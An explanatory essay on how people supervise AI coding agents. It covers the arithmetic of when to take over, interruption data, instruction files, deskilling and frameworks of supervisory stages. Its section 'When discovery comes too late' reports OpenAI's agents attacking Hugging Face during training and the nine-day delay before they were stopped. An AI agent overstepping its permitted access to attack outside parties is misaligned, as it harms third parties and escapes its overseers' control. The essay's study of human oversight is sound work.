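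Comparing the machine with oneself is reasonable. Suppose that taking over costs the developer 10 minutes whether or not the agent was about to fail, and that she would make a damaging mistake herself with probability *q*. Taking over is worthwhile if *p* × *L* is greater than *C* + *q* × *L*, or, rearranged:

*p* − *q* > *C* ÷ *L*

If intervening takes 10 minutes and a failure loses 190, the supervisor should take over only when the agent's probability of failure exceeds hers by more than 5.3 percentage points. If hers is 3 per cent, the agent's must be above 8.3 per cent.

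So people seem to compare roughly the right things, but they may misjudge them. A harmless oddity in the log can lower the developer's trust without changing *p*. Her own skill can decay without her noticing, because she has had no recent chance to fail. If she last moved a database by hand three years ago, she may take over from an agent that would have done better. The formula also shows why redirecting is valuable, since it lets her correct the agent's plan without relying on her own skill at the details.

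### Do experienced users step in more skilfully?

Anthropic's February 2026 study provides some evidence that as people gain experience with Claude Code, they use full automatic approval more often and also interrupt more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5 per cent of turns, while more experienced users interrupted around 9 per cent. A turn lasts from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

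Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. This is good supervision if they step in at the right moments, but the interruption rate doesn't measure whether they do.

Two hypothetical users each interrupt 9 turns out of 100, the same rate as an experienced user, when 10 of the 100 are faulty. The first stops 8 faulty turns and 1 sound one. With the figures used above, she loses 10 minutes on the unnecessary stop and 380 on the two faults she missed, for a total of 390. The second stops 1 faulty turn and 8 sound ones, and loses 1,790 minutes, barely less than the 1,900 she would lose if she never interrupted.

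Users' reasons for interrupting provide some evidence of whether they detect faults. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions and found that in 32 per cent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17 per cent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 14 per cent, the user had received enough help or wanted to do the next step herself. If the 32 per cent applies equally to new and experienced users, interruptions to correct or inform Claude rose from 1.6 per cent of turns among new users to 2.9 per cent among experienced users. The other interruptions provide little such evidence.

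The rise may also have several causes unrelated to skill. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that Claude Code required approval by default at the time, so new users began with prompts. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default on several plans, so today's beginners may behave differently. Some users may also have turned prompts off because of approval fatigue.

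Longer turns could produce the same rise. If a user has a constant 0.5 per cent chance of interrupting after each action, she will interrupt about 5 per cent of turns with 10 actions and about 9 per cent of turns with 19. She would look more watchful even though her behaviour had not changed.

The experienced group is also unusual in how heavily it used Claude Code. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who found Claude Code frustrating had probably stopped using it long before reaching that number. Some of the difference between new and experienced users may therefore come from who kept using it rather than from what they learned.

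The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90 per cent of turns run without intervening. The typical turn lasts only about 45 seconds and most may be sound, so this isn't evidence of neglect. Among companies that use Claude through Anthropic's programming interface, 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent on complex ones. This is more worrying, because people seem to be less involved where an agent has more opportunities to go wrong. Anthropic says both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

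*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent check, using almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their records. In Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5 per cent of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for beginners. But they pushed back about ten times as often, after about 46 per cent of turns, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure.

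Waiting for the agent to finish makes sense when turns are short. The median turn in these sessions lasted about 20 seconds, so a user who waited lost almost no time. The longest 0.1 per cent of turns lasted 55 minutes or more, and waiting for one of those to finish could waste an hour. A user can therefore supervise closely and still interrupt rarely, as long as turns are short.

The two studies differ on whether Claude Code or its users stop the work more often. Anthropic reports that Claude Code asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it, especially on complex tasks. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3 per cent of turns, less often than users interrupted. Their sample consists of early adopters working on public projects, which may explain part of the difference. This matters because a supervisor doesn't have to notice a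 problem herself if the agent asks for help at the right moment.

Experienced users supervise differently from beginners, but neither study shows that they do it better. To find out, researchers could plant faults in some runs and compare how many faults each group stops and how many sound runs it interrupts.

### How often do long tasks need help?

Intervention is still a normal part of successful work on long tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

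This figure covers only successful tasks, so it doesn't measure how often people intervened and the task still failed, or how many of the successes depended on the intervention. A researcher who rescues a failing experiment and one who asks for a different chart may both count as having intervened.

The need for help seems to be falling. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate matters because fewer interventions would be a bad sign if results had become worse. Claude classified both how difficult the tasks were and whether they succeeded.

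But each intervention may become harder as agents do more of the work. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using about 25 hours of agent work for every eight-hour day of human work (a ratio of 3.1 to 1), so nobody can follow all of it as it happens. A researcher who steps in will often have to reconstruct a situation she wasn't watching, like Bainbridge's operator, who arrives in the control room during an emergency.

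### When discovery comes too late

A supervisor can also respond quickly but too late. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

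| Date | Event | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | The attack begins | 0 |
| 13 July | The attack ends | 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI discovers its agents' part and shuts down the service in which they ran | 9 |

On the day of the discovery, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, so almost all of the delay came before then. A quicker way to shut down the service could have shortened the delay by a few hours at most, while an earlier warning could have shortened it by up to nine days. OpenAI later restored the service with more restrictions. It also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks.

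By 20 July the attack had been over for a week, so the shutdown could not prevent it. The damage to Hugging Face no longer counted towards *L* in the stopping formula. OpenAI still had good reason to stop, because the agents might have done something similar again.

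## What does the supervisor learn, and where is it kept?

Stopping an agent prevents another accident only until somebody starts it again. A lasting improvement requires a change in the supervisor's understanding, her organization's procedures, or the instructions the agent reads before it works.

### Recording and analysing

In Sheridan's account, the supervisor learns by recording notable events soon after they happen, and later by analysing her accumulated experience and correcting her mental model of the machine and the task. Park and colleagues summarize this as reflecting on key events and earlier decisions in order to plan better.

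At 23:22, the shop's developer has just refused to let the agent delete the old table. A useful note about this would record the free disk space at that moment, what she had expected the agent to do, and why she refused. The agent's log contains its commands but not her expectations or reasons, and a month later she may remember only that she stopped something.

A supervisor can't see a pattern from one note. Suppose her notes on ten moves show that the agent tried to delete a table in three of them, and that the disk was almost full each time. She had thought the agent was careless about deletions, but now she suspects that it deletes things when it runs out of space, so she would try a bigger disk instead of a sterner warning. She can draw this conclusion only if she also took notes on the seven uneventful moves, because if the disk was almost full in those too, lack of space doesn't explain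 why the agent tried to delete tables only in the other three.

Sheridan and Hennessy thought a computer could do some of the recording. A system that kept data on its operating history could answer questions about what happened when, and help operators learn from their own experience and other people's.

A supervisor may also fail to learn because of what she already believes. Sheridan points out in his March 1984 report that no amount of evidence can change a probability of zero under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that anyone else reads the old database, and then sees an unexplained connection that is 20 times as likely if someone does as if no one does. Her estimate should rise to about 17 per cent, which is high enough to justify investigating. If she had started at zero, her estimate would have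 stayed at zero however many connections she saw.

### Why does success teach so little?

A good agent rarely fails, so its supervisor has to learn mostly from successes, but a bad plan can succeed too. Suppose one shop in five has someone like the accountant, who depends on the old database. A careless plan that ignores such people succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and a careful one 95 per cent. The developer initially thinks her plan is equally likely to be careful or careless. After one success, the probability that it is careful rises only from 50 to 54 per cent, but after one failure it falls to 20 per cent. She would need 13 successes in a row to be 90 per cent sure that her plan was careful.

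Late results make this harder. The developer will probably count the move as a success until the accountant's report fails.

Even a long series of genuine successes leaves considerable doubt. Suppose the agent has completed 50 runs without a fault. The developer can work out how high its failure rate might still be:

1. If each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of 50 faultless runs is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰.
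2. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5 per cent. If the true rate were any higher, 50 faultless runs would be less than a one-in-twenty event.
3. Solving (1 − *p*)⁵⁰ = 0.05 gives *p* = 5.8 per cent.

Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, dividing 3 by the number of faultless runs. Here it gives 3 ÷ 50, or 6 per cent. The shortcut works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

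| Faultless runs | Upper bound, exact | Upper bound, rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, but after 50 faultless runs she can't rule out a rate above 5 per cent, the threshold for stopping the agent in the earlier example. At five runs a week, she would need about 60 weeks without a failure to bring the bound below 1 per cent.

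The calculation assumes that she notices every failure. If she notices only half of them, the bound doubles to about 12 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same, but model updates change its behaviour. Yang and colleagues found that models stopped meeting some requirements after updates. The earlier runs are still some evidence, since the new version probably resembles the old one, but the formula doesn't show how much weight to give them. If the company updates the model every eight weeks, she completes only 40 runs with each version. On those runs alone, the bound never falls below about 7 per cent.

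### Sharing what people learn

Because one supervisor sees few failures, older industries collect reports from many people. In the United States, for example, pilots can report mistakes and near misses confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976.

Suppose an agent makes a certain dangerous mistake once in 500 runs. A supervisor with 50 runs has about a 10 per cent chance of having seen it. If twenty such supervisors share their records, the chance that the mistake appears in them is about 86 per cent.

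An incident report describes one event, such as the failure of the accountant's report. A procedure tells people what to do next time, such as listing every account that has read from the database in the past three months. A procedure can help people who never heard about the incident, but they may skip a step when they are busy if they don't know why it is there, so the procedure should include the reason. Sheridan and Hennessy also wanted operators' lessons to reach the designers, who can sometimes remove a problem so that no procedure is needed.

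Unless a product saves notes between sessions, an AI agent starts each session without any record of the last. Developers therefore write lessons into an instruction file, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which holds rules and project knowledge that the agent reads at the start of each session. Some developers also save routines, instructions or small programs that they can reuse with a single command. Park and colleagues describe developers who use a saved routine to make the agent ask them for missing details before it starts work.

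Park and colleagues call this work "Update Assets" and use it in place of Sheridan's learning function. In 30 Reddit discussions, they marked 230 passages about updating such material, compared with 204 about planning. They chose discussions with many passages about supervision, so these counts don't show how common the practice is among developers in general. Updating a file differs from learning in Sheridan's sense, because the developer may learn something she never writes down, or let the agent write a rule she doesn't understand.

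### Do instruction files improve an agent's work?

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested this on two sets of programming tasks. One set had 300 tasks from popular projects without instruction files, and the other had 138 tasks from 12 less well-known projects whose developers had written their own. Claude Code, Codex with two models, and Qwen Code each did the tasks with and without a file. In some trials, the agent had written the file itself, using the command its maker recommends for this.

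The table shows the average effect of adding a file. The *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if files made no difference to success.

| Tasks | Who wrote the file | Change in success rate | *p*-value | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 from popular projects | AI model | −0.5% | 0.87 | +20% |
| 138 from less well-known projects | AI model | −2% | 0.37 | +23% |
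| 138 from less well-known projects | Developers | +2.4% | 0.21 | Up to +19% |

None of the changes in success is statistically significant, although developers' files did significantly better than those written by models. A rough calculation from the last row gives a plausible range from a loss of about 1 per cent to a gain of about 6 per cent, so the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit.

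The agents generally followed the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files, which helps explain the higher cost. Many of the files they were given contained a project overview, but this didn't help them find the relevant code sooner.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also reports no improvement. It tested two agents without a context file, with the whole file in every prompt, and with pages on separate topics that they could look up. Agents failed because they couldn't write a working solution, and knowing more about the project didn't help with that. The evidence on efficiency is less consistent. The same paper cites research in which instruction files made agents work faster and produce less text.

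These results are a good argument against long, general files, but they are weaker evidence about a single line that records a serious mistake. Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite every task as a detailed description, which left fewer gaps for a file to fill, and they judged success by automatic tests of the code. A rule about listing the database's readers would protect the accountant, but the website's tests would pass with or without it.

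The extra expense may also be small. Developers' files raised the average cost of a task in Claude Code from $1.15 to $1.30. If the shop's developer gave the agent 200 such tasks a year, she would pay $30 more, and avoiding one accident could easily save her that much. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only requirements that the project's ordinary documentation doesn't cover, and testing a file before adopting it.

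### Outdated and conflicting rules

An outdated instruction can do harm if an agent still follows it. Suppose the developer once wrote "all orders are in the old database" and forgot to remove the line after moving to a new one. An agent preparing the next sales summary may read the old database and leave out every recent order.

Gloaguen and colleagues used each project's file as it stood just before the change they were testing. Their averages may therefore include both current and outdated rules, and they don't show how much harm the outdated ones did.

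Rules can also conflict because they were written after different accidents. After customers complained about an interruption, the developer might have written "never take the shop offline before midnight". After another job ran late, she might have added "finish all database work by midnight". Each rule makes sense by itself, but an agent can't follow both if the shop has to be offline during the work. The agent may not point out the conflict, since the models Laddha and colleagues tested rarely did.

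Adding a rule after every mistake also makes the file longer, and models are less likely to follow every rule in a long list. The developer can make old rules easier to remove by writing down when and why she added them. For example, "Until 1 May, do not change the old database, because we are still comparing it with the new one" is easier to delete in June than "Do not change the old database".

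### What happens to the supervisor's own skills?

A file can store a rule, but the supervisor still has to judge whether it applies. Bainbridge worried that people lose skills they no longer use, and researchers have begun to test whether this happens when people rely on AI.

*AI as Teammate* (2026) defines deskilling as losing a skill through disuse. Most of the controlled experiments so far concern a different problem, which is failing to acquire a skill in the first place.

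*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarizes four experiments in which researchers randomly chose who could use AI. The experiments are by Shen and Tamkin; Barcaui; Fan and colleagues; and Liu and colleagues (not the Liu who studied short instructions). *Brainrot* (2026) gives the number of participants in Shen and Tamkin's experiment.

| Experiment | Participants | Task | Result for people who had used AI |
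|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin, 2026 | 52 | Software engineers learned an unfamiliar code library | Scored 17% lower on a quiz and were not significantly faster at the task |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | 1,222 in several trials | Mathematics and reading | Did better with AI, then worse without it, by 0.42 standard deviations |
| Barcaui, 2025 | 120 | Studied with a chatbot or by traditional methods | Scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later |
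| Fan and colleagues, 2025 | 117 | Wrote essays | Wrote better essays, with no detectable difference in knowledge gained |

In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, AI users scored an average of 0.74 standard deviations lower than people who worked without AI. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average AI user did better than only about 23 per cent of the people who worked without it.

How people used AI seems to matter. In Shen and Tamkin's screen recordings, those who engaged with the AI's answers learned more than those who delegated the work. In the trials by Liu and colleagues, most of the harm was among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. But participants chose how to use the AI, and those who were struggling may have been more likely to ask for solutions. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has the same problem. People who had asked for AI help with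 logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked, but the groups may have differed from the start.

In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), unrestricted AI improved high-school students' performance during mathematics practice but lowered it when they later worked without the AI. An AI tutor that gave more structured help largely prevented this harm.

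*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people immediately but had no detectable effect on their later skill. It also cautions that the recent experiments don't establish a lasting loss of skill. Of the four experiments in the table, only Barcaui's is described as testing people weeks later.

The best-known evidence about experienced workers comes from medicine. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study of 19 doctors who performed colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of examinations before they began using AI routinely. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without AI.

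These results are a reason to test for deskilling, but they don't show that AI caused what looks like a substantial loss of skill. The study wasn't a randomized experiment, and the patients examined before and after AI was introduced differed in ways that affect how often doctors find adenomas. Critics also pointed out that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera. The number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had become worse.

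### Do supervisors need different skills?

Someone who supervises an agent may not need all the skills of someone who does the work by hand. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* points out that a person and an AI together are often more capable than the person alone. In a trial of almost 1,000 consultants that *Brainrot* cites, those with AI did better on data science tasks than those without. If the AI is always available, a low score without it may not matter much, and the supervisor would do better to practise planning, giving instructions and checking results. Anthropic's finding that knowing the task matters more than having a software job partly supports this view.

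However, the old skills and the new ones overlap. *Brainrot* reports that the AI users in Shen and Tamkin's experiment were weaker at understanding concepts, reading code and finding errors. A developer needs all three to check an agent's work. She can probably forget the exact spelling of a command without much harm, but she still needs to recognize when a query has left out half the orders.

Some developers already try to protect these skills. Park and colleagues quote one who, to stay engaged, reads the code and talks with the model while it works. Another still writes the difficult parts of a program's structure by hand because this "forces you to understand what the agent is actually building".

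*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a way to test whether an AI tool that checks work weakens the people who use it. A company could introduce the tool to its teams in random order, for example to three more of its twelve teams every three months, so that some teams would have used it for longer than others. Researchers would regularly test how well everyone checks work without the tool. If scores are lower the longer a team has had the tool, the tool is probably the cause, because a general change, such as harder work across the company, would affect all the teams at once.

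The researchers would also give extra training to some people, chosen at random. If it prevented the decline, lost practice would be the likely cause. They would have to measure what people learned, because equal hours don't guarantee equal learning. Watching how people cope when the tool breaks down wouldn't show whether lost practice was to blame, since a difficult task or a change to the system might cause both the breakdown and the poor performance. According to the same paper, the aviation regulator encouraged practice but didn't measure it.

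A test without AI would still not show whether supervisors need different skills. Researchers would also have to test people with the agent running, planting faults in its work and leaving gaps in its instructions to see whether people catch the faults and fill the gaps. If developers who had delegated for a year wrote worse code but caught as many faults and filled as many gaps as before, they would have lost skills that their new job doesn't require. If they also caught fewer faults, they would need to keep doing some of the work themselves.

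## Do the five functions describe how people supervise AI coding agents?

Sheridan's five functions broadly describe how developers supervise coding agents, but developers divide some of the work differently. They write the plan and the first instruction together, treat checking finished work as a separate job from watching the agent, and often leave the agent alone while it runs. Park and colleagues reported this in September 2026 after comparing the five functions with what developers do, and their own version has seven stages.

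### How Park and colleagues studied developers

They recruited 20 regular users of coding agents, all with at least three years of experience in software work or research, and excluded one who couldn't use their normal set-up during the session. The other 19 had between 3 and 26 years of experience and included web developers, graduate students, a product manager and a games developer.

Each participant brought a task from one of their own projects, such as fixing faulty orders in a trading system. They worked on it for about 40 minutes while sharing their screen and thinking aloud. The researchers introduced Sheridan's framework and asked each participant to draw a diagram of how they supervised, made up of stages and loops. The researchers built a draft framework from the first eight sessions and checked it against each of the other 11, which led them to remove one stage and add one loop.

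Seeing Sheridan's framework first may have led participants to divide their work as he did, even though the researchers told them they didn't have to. So where the diagrams agree with Sheridan, they are weak evidence that he was right. The differences are more convincing, although participants who had just seen an old framework may also have looked for ways their own work differed from it.

The sessions were also short, at 40 minutes each. If the shop's developer had started one at 20:00 on the night of her database move, it would have ended just as the agent began its rehearsal. Participants could extend their diagrams to cover other tasks, but only from memory.

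### The seven stages and their loops

- Planning means setting the goal, the limits, the test of success and an intended approach, in words the agent can act on directly.
- Monitoring means observing the agent while it works, and sometimes sending it a message without stopping it.
- Waiting means leaving the agent to work and turning to something else.
- Reviewing means checking finished work against what the developer wanted.
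- Teaching means telling the agent what to correct after a review.
- Manual fixing means making the correction by hand.
- Updating assets means changing lasting material, such as an instruction file, to guide later work. This stage is optional.

A developer revises her plan, often with the agent's help, until it is good enough to hand over. While the agent runs, she may alternate between monitoring and waiting. She then reviews the finished work, usually in more than one way. If she finds a fault, she can either teach the agent, which then starts work again, or fix the fault by hand and review the result. Once she is satisfied, she may update a file before planning the next task.

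Some of these paths closely resemble the loops Sheridan and Hennessy drew. Repeated monitoring with small adjustments is their inner loop. Teaching the agent and letting it run again is much like their intermediate loop, and using updated files in the next plan takes the place of their outer loop.

The new framework also includes a quick return to planning, which theirs lacked. A developer who discovers a fundamental problem while monitoring, such as a disk too small for both databases, stops the agent and makes a new plan.

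### Four forms of oversight

Another study divides similar work into four parts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, report interviews with 17 people who used coding agents in their jobs. They describe four forms of oversight:

- Control in advance means setting limits and supplying background before giving the agent a task. One interviewee kept a list of things the agent must never delete.
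- Joint planning means working out the approach with the agent. Interviewees drafted plans with it, divided large tasks into small ones, and sometimes wrote the crucial lines of code themselves to show what they wanted.
- Real-time monitoring means observing the agent as it works and stepping in when necessary.
- Later review means checking and correcting what the agent has produced.

Interviewees talked most about reviewing agents' work afterward and rarely monitored agents in real time. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because people gave agents small tasks. In important commercial software, an agent typically ran for a few dozen seconds to a minute, so there was little to watch. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and people may behave differently with agents that run for hours.

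The four forms also partly reflect the interview questions, which asked what people did before, during and after an agent's work. Dhanorkar and colleagues therefore call their structure a useful organizing device, not an exact representation. The researchers and 12 of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, but the other five interviewees reported similar experiences.

### One database move in three schemes

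The table classifies events from the shop's database move, and a few added events, under all three schemes. The classifications follow each scheme's definitions as closely as possible, but some events don't fit neatly.

| What the developer does | Sheridan's five functions | Park and colleagues' seven stages | Dhanorkar and colleagues' four forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the command that would delete the old table | Teaching | Updating assets, if the rule is permanent | Control in advance |
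| Agrees the goal, limits and method with the agent | Planning | Planning | Joint planning |
| Writes the first instruction | Teaching | Planning | Joint planning |
| Reads the log and asks for smaller batches | Monitoring | Monitoring | Real-time monitoring |
| Answers email while the agent copies orders | None | Waiting | None |
| Stops the agent before it deletes the old table | Intervening | No separate stage | Real-time monitoring |
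| Compares the finished databases | Monitoring | Reviewing | Later review |
| Tells the agent to copy some missing orders | Teaching | Teaching | Later review |
| Copies a missing order herself | Intervening | Manual fixing | Later review |
| Works out why the accountant's report failed | Learning | None, unless she records it | None |
| Adds a rule about the accountant to the instruction file | Teaching, for the next job | Updating assets | Control in advance |

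The two newer schemes place the instruction file at different stages of the work. Park and colleagues treat updating it as the last thing a developer does after a task, while Dhanorkar and colleagues treat it as part of preparing for one. Both are right, because updating the file after one task also prepares for the next.

### Planning and the first instruction

A coding agent can act on a plan written in ordinary language, so developers no longer need a separate step to give it its first instruction. One participant in the study by Park and colleagues said, "the planning itself was the teaching".

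The two kinds of work can still go wrong in different ways. If the developer didn't know that the accountant used the old database, she needs to investigate the system before she continues. If she knew but forgot to write it down, she may only need someone to compare her instruction with what she meant.

Putting a plan into words is still difficult. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed someone who compared writing a prompt to telling a coherent story, which is hard to do in the 15 seconds he gave it. It therefore makes sense to describe planning and the first instruction as one activity, but anyone investigating a failure should separate them.

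### Why review deserves its own stage

Sheridan's monitoring includes both watching the agent copy orders and comparing the databases afterwards. Developers treat these as separate jobs, for good reason. Someone watching an agent can stop a mistake before it spreads, but only if she notices it in time. A reviewer can reread the code, run tests and try the program herself, but the mistake may already have done damage.

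The separation also affects which evidence applies. Mackworth's watchers had only a moment to notice each double jump of the pointer, so his results apply more to monitoring than to review. A reviewer may also get tired and careless, but she has other difficulties. Interviewees told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent's code was harder to check than their own because they understood it only superficially. They also felt they had to review everything again after each correction, in case the agent had changed something else.

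To save time, interviewees used four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the results for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject well enough to judge.

One developer had released a feature written in Go, a language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had read every line and said the code "looked legit", but reading every line doesn't help much if the reader can't recognize a mistake.

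Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as ways to cope with more output than anyone could check in full. How dangerous a shortcut is depends on what it leaves out. If the shop's developer relies on the website's automatic tests, she could miss 200 lost orders, because the site works without them. She would find the loss by comparing the two databases, without reading any of the agent's code.

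### Is waiting part of supervision?

Participants described waiting as a separate stage. One used the time to plan and start another task, while a second did other work or watched YouTube. Sheridan's list includes neither use of the time.

Sheridan's list doesn't need a function for waiting, because it covers only what a supervisor has to do to keep a machine working properly, and watching YouTube during the wait isn't part of that. Park and colleagues describe the stages of a developer's working day, so leaving out the waiting would be misleading.

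Deciding when to come back is part of supervision, because it is the same as deciding how often to check, which Sheridan treated as part of monitoring. The waiting stage is therefore a useful description of the time between checks, but not a sixth function.

### What happened to intervening and learning?

Park and colleagues don't name a stage for intervening, but developers still do it. The stages divide correction between teaching the agent and fixing the work by hand, and both come after review. Developers usually fixed something themselves because it was quicker than explaining it. Correcting finished work is much easier than taking over from a machine in an emergency, as Bainbridge's operators had to, because nothing gets worse while the developer reads the code.

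Stopping a running agent has no stage of its own and appears only as the path from monitoring back to planning. This may suit small programming jobs, in which a developer can discard the result, but it hides the most important decision of the database move, which was to keep the agent from deleting the old table. The two minutes the developer spent doing this should have their own name, and "intervening" describes them well.

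Updating assets, which takes the place of learning, covers more than instruction files. One developer on Reddit kept a file of the agent's mistakes and had the agent add to it. Others turned repeated corrections into hooks, small programs that run automatically at set points in the agent's work. For example, a hook can run a test after every edit, whether or not the model would have chosen to.

But Park and colleagues' framework has no stage for the developer's own learning. One developer read the agent's reasoning partly to learn how to direct it better next time. Another occasionally rewrote a risky piece of code without the agent, "just to keep the map in my head". Both were learning in Sheridan's sense, and Park and colleagues say that maintaining an understanding of the agent's work is a major demand on developers. Their framework would be more complete if it included both the developer's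 learning and the files.

### What did developers discuss on Reddit?

Park and colleagues next applied their seven stages to online discussions. They collected 41,757 posts published on three Reddit forums between 17 May and 17 August 2026. They filtered these by category and with an AI model, which left 4,390 threads containing at least one passage about supervision. They ranked the threads by the number of such passages and kept the top 102, which contained 12,912 comments.

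Three researchers marked 1,114 passages in a random sample of 30 of these threads. The table compares these passages with the time the shop's developer spent on the night of the move. Her 40 minutes of planning include writing the first instruction.

| Stage | Passages | Share of passages | Minutes in the database move | Share of minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing | 366 | 33% | 18 | 11% |
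| Updating assets | 230 | 21% | 0 | 0% |
| Planning | 204 | 18% | 40 | 24% |
| Teaching | 127 | 11% | 5 | 3% |
| Waiting | 74 | 7% | 95 | 57% |
| Monitoring | 73 | 7% | 8 | 5% |
| Manual fixing | 40 | 4% | 0 | 0% |

The times are invented and leave out the two minutes she spent refusing the permission prompt, which don't belong to any stage. They show how far the number of passages about a stage could differ from the time it takes. Waiting takes up more than half the night, but there isn't much to say about it, while people have plenty of complaints and recommendations about review.

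The counts fail to measure time for other reasons too. A sentence about a two-minute check counts the same as one about a two-day check. A passage about one agent reviewing another's code also counts as review, although the developer may spend no time on it. Ranking threads by their number of passages favours long discussions.

The instructions for the AI model that first tagged the threads also defined teaching differently from the framework. The framework treats a message to a running agent as monitoring, but the instructions counted any new direction given after work had begun as teaching. Under that definition, the developer's request for smaller batches would be teaching. The researchers corrected tags they disagreed with, but they could see the model's tags while they worked and may have been influenced by some of them. The 366 passages on review and 73 on monitoring are therefore good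 evidence that people in these threads had more to say about review, but they don't show that developers spend five times as long on it.

The discussions are more useful for showing how one problem can involve several stages of supervision. An agent that adds unrequested features may have misread the plan. The developer might notice the features while monitoring the agent or only at review, and she then has to teach it to remove them. One developer warned that repeated corrections can make things worse, because in a long session the agent "starts building on its own previous assumptions".

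### Do people and machines really divide the work?

All three schemes describe what the person does. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) argue that designers need to look at the relationship between the person and the machine instead. They mainly criticize the ten-level scale of automation, but also supervisory control, which they describe as giving tasks to machines and then monitoring them. In their view, it divides the work as if each part could be done separately, and so overlooks how much the person and the machine depend on each other.

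In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) distinguish hard dependencies, which are necessary for the job, from soft ones, which are opportunities to do it better, such as when a colleague mentions that she is running late. The job can continue without her message, but knowing lets other people change their plans.

When a person relies on a helper, the helper may in turn rely on the person. A blind person may rely on a guide dog to find a safe path, and the dog then relies on the person to decide where they are going. Similarly, once the shop's developer relies on the agent to find out who reads the old database, the agent relies on her to say which of those readers matter.

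To help designers find such dependencies, Johnson and colleagues propose listing what each side does and what it needs from the other. A shortened version for the database move might look like this:

| Part of the job | What the developer needs from the agent | What the agent needs from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing the plan | A list of accounts that read the old database | A decision about which must keep working |
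| Copying the orders | A warning if the work is running late | The time by which the shop must reopen |
| Finishing | An honest account of what it didn't check | A decision about whether the result is acceptable |

The warning in the second row is a soft dependency. The agent can finish copying without giving it, but if the developer hears at 23:30 that the copying will take until 00:20, she can still reconnect the old database and reopen the shop on time, which she can't do if she only hears at midnight.

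### Agents that propose plans and ask questions

The objection is stronger for today's coding agents than for a machine that only follows commands. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that planning was a kind of negotiation, in which they might ask the agent why it proposed a certain way of organizing the code. Some developers on Reddit had two models write separate plans and then combine the best ideas from each. It would be hard to say afterwards which part of the plan was the developer's.

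The agent's questions present a similar problem. Suppose the agent finds an account that has read the old database once a month and asks whether that account should keep working. The developer remembers that the accountant uses it and says yes. Her answer counts as teaching on Sheridan's list, but the list has no entry for the agent's question that prompted it.

Two developers could therefore carry out all five functions equally well and get different results because only one has an agent that asks questions. This matters in practice because the models that Trinh and colleagues tested often failed to ask. A company that looked only at the developers' work might train the one with worse results when it should have changed the agent.

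### What can a defender of the five functions reply?

Sheridan's account was less one-sided than this objection suggests. His robot subordinate reported its difficulties and concerns, and the ideal system that he and Hennessy described would warn the supervisor and suggest actions. Johnson and colleagues' brief description of supervisory control also leaves out teaching, intervening and learning, where much of the exchange between person and machine takes place.

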